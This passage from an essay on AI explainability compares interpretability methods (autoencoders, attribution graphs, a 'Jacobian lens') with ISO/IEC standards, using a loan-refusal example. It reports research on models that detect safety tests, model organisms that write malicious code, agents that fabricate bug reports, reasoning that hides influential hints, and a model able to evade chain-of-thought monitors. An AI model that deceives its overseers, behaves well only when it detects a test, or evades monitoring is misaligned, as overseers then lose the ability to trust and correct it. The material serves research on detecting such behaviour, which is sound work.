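If the streets feature has an activity of 5, and a small increase in it lowers a later "creditworthy" feature by 0.2 per unit, its estimated contribution to that feature is −1. Repeating this for many pairs of features gives an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the network got from one input to one output. The estimate assumes that large changes have proportionally the same effect as small ones. This assumption can be badly wrong in a neural network because units switch on and off.

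Finally, the researchers intervene by setting the streets feature to zero, letting the network finish its calculation and comparing the score with their prediction. If the score doesn't change, either their account is wrong or the network has another route to the same result. They then have to revise the description or divide the layer up differently.

Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and looking for it in the activations. They often use a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict the concept from the activations. If a probe can recover an applicant's street, the information is present in the network, but the street may not affect the score, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

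### How much the features leave out

Researchers can measure coverage by replacing a layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the network performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that doing this to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with an autoencoder of 16 million features made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, performance fell by 10 per cent when the autoencoder was trained on data for the task, and by 40 per cent when it was trained on general text. Features that look sensible to a reader can still omit information the network depends on.

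A bigger autoencoder makes smaller errors, but this is an improvement only up to a point. In the extreme case, it would have one feature for each example it was trained on, so the bank's features would amount to a list of past applicants.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the text researchers choose to train it on. Autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did. Failing to find a feature therefore doesn't show that the network lacks it, so the bank's engineers couldn't rule out a streets feature just because their search found none.

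The method sometimes works very well. On a standard test of whether sentences are grammatical, researchers found a single feature whose activity was more accurate than the official labels. But Sharkey and colleagues say that in most cases no small set of features matches a concept people want to use.

They also have more basic doubts. Autoencoders describe activations, but the weights carry out the computation, and researchers still need a lot of extra analysis to get from one to the other. There is also no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. The review's contributors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, and many of them work on these methods, so its criticisms are unlikely to stem from an outsider's misunderstanding.

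### Words that Claude is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of reading activations that uses the model's own vocabulary as ready-made labels, instead of training an autoencoder and then working out what its features mean. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the research on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*.

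Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change. For each layer, they compute

J = average of (change in the final layer's activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

over a thousand sample texts, counting effects on later tokens as well as the current one. They multiply a layer's activations by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general disposition to say a word from whatever happens in one particular text.

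In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, including animals and countries, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five candidates in 88 per cent of trials.

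To test whether any large change related to rugby would have had the same effect, the researchers recorded the model's full internal representation of each concept and split it in two. One part consisted of a few lens directions and typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest, rescaled to the same size, succeeded in 5 per cent. That smaller effect disappeared when the researchers also stopped the rest from re-creating the word in later layers. This is good evidence that a small part of the activations largely determines what the model reports.

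The lens also picks up intermediate results. The researchers had Claude work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about an old painting. "Nine" appeared in the lens, followed by "seven" in later layers, although neither number was in the text Claude was writing.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from outside experts, highlights an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and gave the old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word in the lens therefore explains Claude's answers about the language, but not which language it writes in. Without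 this experiment, someone who saw "Spanish" in the lens could easily have believed that it explained both.

Coverage is limited here too. The part of the activations that the lens can describe accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in any layer, though variance does not measure importance. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The basic lens can label only concepts that fit in a single token.

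The lens can miss information that the model is using, even when a suitable label exists. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to guess the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, Claude supplied one, but the label "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It appeared only when they asked which part of speech would come next. So even if the lens showed no sign of addresses in the bank's network, the network could still be using them.

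Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability work on language models, reports an independent check in his review in the same collection. He and two junior colleagues reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, but the effects were weaker and less tidy. For example, swapping words in the activations had a weak positive effect on the model's answers. The phenomenon is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Claude, though the detailed figures may well be.

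Nanda also considers how the intervention experiments could mislead. Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model first finds France and then looks up its capital, replacing France with another country should change the answer. But the same could happen if the model's representations of France and Paris simply overlap, with no intermediate step. In that case, replacing Paris directly should work about as well. In Claude, replacing the country worked significantly better at the layers where the intermediate step should be. In Qwen, there was little difference on some prompts. A successful intervention can therefore fit more than one account of the computation, and researchers need further experiments to choose between them.

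### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

A field that hopes to end confusion about networks has produced some confusion about its own name. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that identifies causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its internal representations;
- any research that describes a model's internals;
- any research by the community that formed around Olah's work;
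- any research on interpretability, especially of language models.

Suppose a linguist reports that certain neurons are more active on past-tense verbs, but does not intervene on those neurons. Her work is mechanistic in the second and fourth senses but not in the first. It is mechanistic in the third sense only if she belongs to the mechanistic interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote another researcher's suspicion that the label mainly reflects "the authors' social network".

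This happened because two groups were studying the same models. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing analyses of the insides of language networks since at least 2016 and had held their own workshop since 2018. Olah's community began with images and moved to language in 2021. Many of its members came from outside the discipline because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums, where the older group often did not see them. Members of the older group complained that the newcomers were reinventing published methods, but many later adopted the label because it had begun to attract students and grants. The field now even uses the methods behind saliency maps, which Olah had coined the term to exclude.

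The causal sense has a looser and a stricter version. If a text runs A B A B A, a language model will usually predict B, partly because of a mechanism that finds an earlier A and looks up what came after it. Demonstrating this mechanism counts as mechanistic work under the looser version. Some would also require researchers to trace the whole path from input to output, which includes explaining how the model recognises the repetition and how finding the earlier B leads it to write another. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that most early work in the field would not meet this stricter standard.

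In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out a definition with four conditions, drawing on a long debate among philosophers of science about what makes an explanation causal. The bank's case shows what each condition excludes.

| Condition | What the explanation must do | An explanation of the bank's refusals that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Concern the network, not the system around it | "The manager raised the cut-off" |
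| Ontic | Refer to real entities inside the network | A short list of rules that imitates the network's decisions |
| Causal-mechanistic | Give a continuous, step-by-step causal chain | "People with missed payments tend to get low scores" |
| Falsifiable | Lead to predictions that someone can test | "The network takes everything into account" |

The first condition separates this field from the ISO/IEC standards, which cover the whole system, including the manager's cut-off. An explanation can meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition in full without mentioning the cut-off.

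Taken strictly, the definition excludes much of the field's everyday work. Under the second condition, an autoencoder's features qualify only if they are real parts of the network, and Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the theory of superposition behind those features is true or merely useful. The Jacobian lens has difficulty meeting the third condition. Nanda classes it as a way to find the variables in a computation, which reveals little about the steps that produce them.

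### From true accounts to useful ones

Olah and colleagues wanted true, testable statements about small parts of a network. Sharkey and colleagues allow practical success as a measure of understanding, and Nanda puts even more weight on it. He regards the lens as a crude approximation to what the model does and mainly cares whether it is close enough to help. He expects it to miss important things and raise false alarms, and would not be surprised if it didn't help in a particular investigation. But he says that basically no existing technique in the field does better.

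The lens has some successes by this measure. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude fabricated search results, words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection" appeared in the lens. This suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model reads. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading, so the lens would have given him a new idea. He thinks the lens is good at suggesting hypotheses but less good at confirming them.

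One of the safety tests shows why confirmation is harder. In a scenario that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, possibly because the model represented the situation as a test. This matters to developers because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test has not passed it. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing such representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had been absent. But removing "fake" from the activations also makes the model less likely to write the word, and Nanda notes that this alone could change its later behaviour. The experiment does not fully separate this effect from the effect of making the model less able to detect the test.

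A training experiment gives stronger causal evidence, though on a narrow question. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on principles such as honesty whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for them. They then had it report on progress, without interruptions, in 27 cases where an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. When the researchers removed 176 lens directions connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them made no difference to the model without the training. In a second test, with 100 role-plays, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement, so the words the researchers had chosen did not cover everything the model had learned.

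### Is it worth trying to understand the whole network?

Supporters of the field point out that researchers can record every activation in a network, change any one of them and run the same input again, which is impossible with a brain. The need to do so is also growing. Developers can now learn a lot from the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, but Nanda expects this to become less informative because more capable models can do more of their reasoning internally. If a model planned to deceive its users, the plan might then exist only in its activations.

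Critics doubt that this kind of analysis can adequately address such a danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite researchers who consider it infeasible to understand a large model as the sum of its parts, since concepts can combine in ways that depend on the structure of the whole text. They also report that people worried about catastrophic AI risk, who gave the field much of its energy, have questioned its value. The coverage figures support the critics. Even after years of work, a reconstruction of a single GPT-4 layer with millions of features left out so much that the model, when run with it, performed as if it had received only a tenth of its training.

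The two camps are partly discussing different tasks. A researcher can discover that the bank's network marks down certain streets by finding one mechanism and showing by intervention that it changes scores, without understanding the rest of the network. To certify that the network uses no improper information, the researcher would need to account for nearly everything in it, which current methods are far from able to do. Mechanistic interpretability can therefore already provide evidence that a system has a fault, but hardly any evidence that it is free of hidden ones. The critics are right about assurance, but they would be wrong to conclude that partial knowledge is worthless, since most investigations start from a particular suspicion.

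Most of the people who conduct these investigations work for the developers. Gurnee and colleagues present the lens as a tool for safety audits, and tried it on models that they or others had deliberately trained to misbehave. In one that tended to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". Nanda wants to use the lens when auditing Google's Gemini, and hopes Anthropic's future model cards, which describe a model and its test results, will include results from the lens. He warns that models deliberately trained to misbehave may be unusually easy cases, because such training can make a model's activations represent the planted behaviour all the time.

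*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) suggests that procedures to counter a model's opacity also benefit the company itself, by improving its understanding of how its system works and where it is weak. This understanding is closer to the purpose of mechanistic interpretability than anything in the bank's letters to applicants.

Existing standards can accommodate these results, even where they were not written with such methods in mind. Under TS 6254, most of this work would count as post hoc interpretation, because it analyses a model after training. Removing a feature to measure the effect would be a kind of ablation, which belongs to the family of empirical analysis. Both families also include methods that reveal nothing about mechanisms, so a developer who has examined a network's internal computation should say so explicitly. The results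 could have a more specific use under IEEE 7001, whose level 4 for accident investigators requires a log of the reasons for a robot's decisions. For a neural network, it was unclear what such a log could contain. It could record words from a lens, but some of these might be false alarms, so the log would meet the standard's requirement for honest information only if someone had confirmed the entries by intervention.

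A rejected applicant could do little with a list of features or a ranking of words. Someone at the bank would have to turn it into a sentence she can understand, and each simplification could make that sentence a less accurate description of what the network computed.

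## Must an explanation state what caused the output?

What the bank tells the applicant could be true, relevant and easy to understand, and still have nothing to do with the network's calculation. Suppose the bank writes that it refused the loan because she had missed three payments. She did miss them, and the bank's lending policy allows it to refuse anyone who has. But the network gave her a low score because of the street she lives on, and would have given her the same score if she had always paid on time. The bank's letter can count as an explanation under ISO and IEC's definitions, but most researchers who study neural networks would not accept it as one.

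### Rationale and justification

The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 has separate terms for two kinds of reason. A *rationale* is information, or an analysis of information, on which a system bases its decisions. A *justification* is information "sufficient to choose a given decision" from the possible outcomes. According to the notes, a rationale for a single decision identifies causes that affected the decision process, while a justification identifies causes relevant to the decision without assuming which ones affected it.

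A justification can identify "causes" that played no part in the decision, because the draft defines a cause as any circumstance that *can* lead to a given decision, such as the presence or absence of a factor, or its interaction with other factors. Three missed payments can lead to a refusal. Under this definition they are a cause even for an applicant whose score they did not affect, though in ordinary English they would only be a possible cause.

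In the draft, an explanation can express either one, so the bank's letter qualifies. The system can also count as explainable, because the "reasons" its audience must comprehend may be of either kind. The definitions don't require the bank to tell the applicant which kind she received.

This is hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC's objectives for explainability, which in the draft include finding the causes of an incorrect decision and making sure that a system decided for the right reasons. A justification can't do either. If the applicant was a good customer and the bank's engineers used the letter to find out why the network had turned her down, they would check the payment records, when the fault was in how the network treats addresses. The draft has an annex on the dangers of overly persuasive explanations, but it still uses one word for both justifications and accounts of what caused the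 output.

### Causal, epistemic and justificatory explanations

TR 24028, the 2020 report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued, separates the possibilities more clearly. It distinguishes three modes of explaining a result after the fact:

- A *causal* explanation traces how the system processed its inputs to produce the result.
- An *epistemic* explanation gives grounds for thinking the result true. It describes the part of the world that the system models, not the system.
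- A *justificatory* explanation gives the principles, facts and standards that make the decision fair and valid. It is incomplete unless it mentions the surrounding institutions, such as regulations and the organisation's own procedures.

The report illustrates the difference with a credit decision in which the applicant's gender weighed heavily. That fact partly explains what caused the decision, but it does not establish how gender relates to the ability to repay, or by what standard a lender could justify using it. The causal explanation is true, but it reveals a decision that the lender may be unable to defend. The bank's letter about missed payments, by contrast, gives a good defence but conceals what caused the decision.

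Different evidence would refute each mode, which is a good reason to keep them apart:

| Mode | What the bank might tell the applicant | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Your missed payments lowered your score | The score stays the same when engineers delete the missed payments from her record |
| Epistemic | People who miss three payments default more often | Repayment records show no such difference |
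| Justificatory | Our policy and the law allow us to refuse you | The policy or the law does not allow it |

In her case the first statement is false, and the other two may well be true.

TR 24028 calls the modes "different, but equally valid", depending on what a stakeholder wants to understand, and says a full explanation can contain all three. A causal explanation can also be given at several levels. An engineer could explain the same output by describing the shape of an object in a picture, the value of a vector or the electrical charge in a processor's register, since all of these are part of its causal history, and the right level depends on the purpose. TR 24028 adds that a causal explanation, unlike the other two modes, can support predictions about how the result would change if someone altered the inputs.

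### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's *faithfulness* and its *plausibility*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language.) By these definitions, the bank's letter is plausible but unfaithful.

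The design of some methods makes plausible but unfaithful explanations likely. Developers can train a text generator on explanations that people have written and attach it to a model, so that every prediction comes with a reason. The generator learns to imitate human explanations, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of this kind. The judge acts on it, believing that it shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may therefore be the worst case, because an obviously bad one would at least have put the judge on guard.

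They also argue that people's ratings of explanations can't measure faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. If the bank asked a thousand applicants whether its letters made sense, it would learn only how plausible the letters were.

Measuring whether explanations help people do their work also doesn't show whether the explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to show what its answer depended on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though every explanation they saw was false.

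Researchers therefore test explanations against the model. Jacovi and Goldberg find that the existing tests depend on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful, as the bank's two ways of scoring late fees show. The second is that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, it reasons about them similarly. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes to the decision independently of the rest. If that is right, deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should change the decision, and deleting the lowest-ranked parts should not.

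TR 24028's "continuity" and "selectivity" are much the same as the tests that follow from the second and third assumptions. Standards writers therefore already had ways to check causal claims in 2020, but the 2025 draft's definition of explanation does not require them. The bank's letter would fail the selectivity test, because deleting the missed payments does not change the applicant's score.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same scepticism to models that people call inherently interpretable, including the kind Rudin recommends. Many researchers once treated a language model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word, as a ready-made explanation of its output, but later studies cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who calls a model inherently interpretable has to prove it with the same tests as everyone else.

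Like Rudin, they expect any explanation that simplifies a model to be wrong for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or region of inputs rather than demand perfection. The bank might find that its letters were accurate for salaried applicants but unreliable for the self-employed, and could then use them only for the first group.

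*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses this distinction, including both terms and the idea of degrees, and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Some explanation methods fail a simple check of this kind, because they give the same output after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An experiment at Anthropic offers an unusually clear example of a plausible explanation alongside evidence of what the model did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model. The researchers used one of these graphs to examine how the model adds 36 and 59.

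The model computes the sum along two paths at the same time. One path combines features for numbers of roughly the right size and gives the result "the sum is near 92". The other uses a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and gives the result "the sum ends in 5". The researchers compare this feature to an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The model then combines the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

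Asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph for the longer conversation, traced back from the 95, contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text. It learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until its answers were correct, and nothing made its descriptions match its method.

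They tested the last-digit feature by intervention on another task where it was active, predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To do this, the model has to add the volume number to a year ending in 9. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit. The graphs leave out much of what the model does, so it may use more than the two paths, but the only evidence that it carried the 1 is its own reply.

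None of the standards discusses this example. Applying their wording to the model's reply gives these verdicts:

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Arguable | The digits it names did influence the result, but the carrying did not |
| TS 6254 draft | An explanation | The method is sufficient to reach 95, so it is a justification |
| TR 24028 | A good epistemic explanation, but a false causal one | It shows why 95 is correct, not how the model got there |
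| IEEE 7001 | Fails | The information has to be honest, and part of it is false |
| NIST's four principles (2021) | Fails one of them | It gives a reason that people understand, but the reason is inaccurate |
| NIST's framework (2023) | Fails as explainability | It misdescribes the mechanism |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | Plausible, and mostly unfaithful | Only the step with the ones digits resembles what the model did |

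The model was asked how it got the answer, which is a question about cause. The same reply would have satisfied a teacher who wanted to know why 36 and 59 make 95.

The difference starts to matter when the model makes mistakes. If the approximate path had come out at 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the model would have been wrong by exactly ten. A person who believed the explanation about carrying would conclude that the model had forgotten to carry, look for a step that does not exist, and leave the poor estimate uncorrected.

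### How often reasoning models admit to using a hint

Developers read a language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to check for errors and bad intentions. This reasoning is closer to a causal explanation than the model's reply about addition, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to produce the answer. But it can also be false. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph suggested that it was guessing. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did take the square root of 64, as it had written.

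Tracing a graph for each answer is slow, so most studies use a quicker test. Researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, the explanation mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights.

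Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights. He gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each type in turn. The hint always pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, one told the model that it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, and one claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced, and then calculated

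faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all influenced answers)

By Young's main measure, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 answers influenced by the five types of hint that used text. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

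Models acknowledged some types of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5 per cent. This is inconvenient for a bank, where a loan officer who asks a language model to assess an application is much more likely to mention a colleague's opinion, or what the model decided last time, than to supply stolen data.

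These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main measure used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. His second method first searched for certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and accepted any reasoning that contained one. It put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. Reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as worked out independently would pass the second test and should fail the first. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate. His rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8 per cent, was also nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. The studies show that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer, but no single percentage is reliable.

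Users see even fewer acknowledgements than these rates suggest. Using a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If the bank based its letters on the final answers, it could send the applicant an explanation that left out what had influenced the decision, even if it held a fairly accurate record of that influence.

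*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without artificial hints planted in them. Researchers can detect it from contradictions, for instance when a model answers "yes" both to whether one river is longer than another and to whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

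Developers also want to know whether someone reading the chain of thought could catch the model misbehaving, which they call *monitorability*. This differs slightly from accuracy, because reasoning that misdescribes many steps may still reveal a plan to cheat, while accurate reasoning may omit the one thing a monitor needs. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability, which the GPT-6 Astra model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes as "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI concluded that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them, so it shows more about Astra's ability to do so than its tendency. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and found it less likely overall than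 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. Still, companies now have less reason than a year earlier to rely on written reasoning to explain a model's behaviour.

### What a person contesting a decision needs

The standards side has a good reply to the researchers. According to TR 24028, justificatory explanations are valuable because they make a system easier to contest. Such an explanation gives an argument for the result, so the person affected can answer it with a counter-argument and seek a reversal or redress.

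A causal explanation often gives a refused loan applicant nothing to dispute. If the bank told her that she had missed three payments, she could produce a receipt for one of them, or she could argue that the bank's policy is unlawful. But if it sent her a faithful attribution graph showing which features had lowered her score, she could not dispute the activity of a feature. Even a full causal account that she understood completely would not tell her whether the bank was entitled to refuse her. Similarly, an appeal court considers whether a judge's written reasons support the verdict, and cannot check whether those reasons led the judge to it.

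However, the reply works only if the stated grounds affect the decision. Suppose the applicant shows that she missed only two payments, and the bank corrects her record and runs the network again. The score is as low as before because of her street, so the bank still refuses the loan even though she disproved its stated reason. The bank could keep sending letters with new sufficient reasons for as long as her record contained something to criticise.

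The bank can prevent this in two ways. It can make sure that its letters state the causes, so that refuting them changes the score. Or it can bind itself to the grounds it gives, by having a loan officer decide the case again on those grounds alone, without the network's score. The second way works even if the grounds in the letter didn't cause the original score, because they determine the new decision. TR 24028 seems to refer to something like this when it describes the result as open to reassessment in the light of counter-arguments. The definitions in the TS 6254 draft don't require a bank to bind itself in this way, so it could issue justifications that commit it to nothing.

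Resolving some complaints requires knowing what caused the decision, whatever the bank has promised to explain. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether her gender or the street she lives on affected the decision. Giving her another acceptable reason doesn't settle that, because a lender that discriminates might give the same reason. It would be sensible for the bank to state in its letter which kind of reason it is giving. TS 6254 already calls the two kinds "rationale" and "justification", and a regulator could require the bank to label each stated reason as one or the other and to provide evidence for every rationale.

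### When several causal accounts fit

Machine-learning researchers want explanations to describe what the model really did, which suggests that there is one correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively and found a great many descriptions that passed the field's own tests.

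Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A bank might use this to flag an application when one credit agency reports a missed payment and the other does not. There is more than one way to work it out:

- Check that at least one agency reports a missed payment, and that they don't both do so.
- Check whether only the first agency reports one, then whether only the second does, and flag the application if either is the case.

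The two procedures always give the same answer, but they go through different intermediate steps. The question is which of them the network uses.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed the function without error. They found 85 that did. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as "both" or "at least one", that were consistent with the neuron's activity. Circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings, for a total of 45,543.

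Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with a procedure and looking for neurons that might carry it out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the procedure, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. This is a demanding causal test, close to the interventions that researchers use on language models. The team tried only two of the 56 procedures they had listed and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two.

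Other networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer readings, but there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

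These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why, and in their experiments, choosing the simplest account did not narrow the options to one. Stricter tests might help, such as requiring an account to cover every state of the network and to give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. Researchers could also stop requiring a unique account and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. That would narrow the gap between the two sides, because a researcher who accepts several incompatible accounts as useful no longer insists on the one true cause.

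Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible even if they describe the same procedure and differ only in which neurons carry it out. Their result therefore matters less to the bank's applicant, who wants to know whether her street affected her score, not which neurons were involved. The engineers can change the street in her application, leave everything else alone and run the network again. If the score rises, the street made a difference, however many circuits could have carried the effect. The test can miss a cause that overlaps with another. If her street and her missed payments were each enough for a refusal, changing only one leaves the refusal in place, and the engineers have to change both to see what happened.

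A test like this can also rule out a false account without identifying a single true one. The bank blamed only the missed payments in its letter, but her score does not change when the engineers delete them.

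## Who has to understand, and how that is tested

Suppose the bank's engineers change the street in the application, run the network again and find that the applicant's address caused the refusal. They now have a true causal explanation, recorded as two scores in a table. An engineer will understand it immediately, but the applicant may not know what the scores measure or how large a difference matters. The bank still has to find an explanation she can understand.

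In TS 6254, ISO and IEC define explainability for "a given human audience". Machine-learning researchers more often refer to people in general. Lipton's simulatability requires that a person can work through the model, and Rudin favours models with few terms because people can hold only so much in mind. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms to a human". Under this definition, the human could be an engineer with time to study the model or an applicant reading a decision letter.

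### One chart for two readers

A popular tool called SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit or blame for a single prediction. Suppose a second applicant, who has missed payments and only a short time in his job, scores 2, while an average applicant scores 10. The engineers work out what the network would give him if one or both of these details were average:

| Details that are his own | Score |
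|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Missed payments only | 6 |
| Short employment only | 9 |
| Both | 2 |

SHAP averages each feature's effect over all the possible orders of adding the features. His missed payments lower the score by 4 if the engineers add them first (from 10 to 6) and by 7 if they add them second (from 9 to 2), so the chart shows −5.5. For short employment the two effects are −1 and −4, so the chart shows −2.5. The two averages add up to the full 8-point drop from 10 to 2.

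An engineer who knows about the averaging can read this chart correctly. The applicant will probably conclude that a clean payment record would have raised his score by 5.5 points to 7.5, when it would actually have raised it to 9. If the cut-off is 8, he will wrongly believe that the bank would have refused him anyway. Under TS 6254, the chart can make the system explainable to engineers but not to applicants.

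Audiences also want explanations for different purposes. ISO/IEC expect developers to use them to find and fix bugs, users to decide how much to rely on a system, and service providers to show that they comply with the law. TS 6254 treats users and "AI subjects", the people a system affects, as separate stakeholders. The loan officer and the applicant are therefore different audiences under TS 6254, but it is unclear where the applicant belongs under IEEE 7001. In *Gamut*, a study of how professional data scientists interpret models, participants tailored their explanations to their audiences and often had to balance simplicity against completeness.

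Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the right explanation depends partly on how much time people have and how they group information. Someone at a hospital bedside has to understand it quickly, while a scientist may spend hours on it. Experts also combine details into larger units. A credit analyst might see high card balances, several recent loan applications and a new overdraft as one pattern, a borrower in trouble, where an applicant sees three unrelated facts. If people can hold about seven things in mind, as Rudin argues, the analyst can understand a larger model than the applicant.

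Doshi-Velez and Kim think nobody needs an explanation when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied and tested a problem so well that they trust the system. Their example is machines that sort post by postal code. Explanation becomes necessary when developers can't fully specify what they want. The bank wants its lending to be fair, but it cannot list every form of unfairness for the network to avoid. Someone then has to read the explanation and notice what the developers left out, and that person needs to know about lending and the people it affects as well as about networks.

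### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. The bank could have loan officers handle applications with and without explanations, and check whether the explanations help them catch more of the network's mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the explanations compared with ones that people have written. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the explanations serve their purpose.

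*Human-grounded* evaluation uses people, often without special training, and a simpler task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three:

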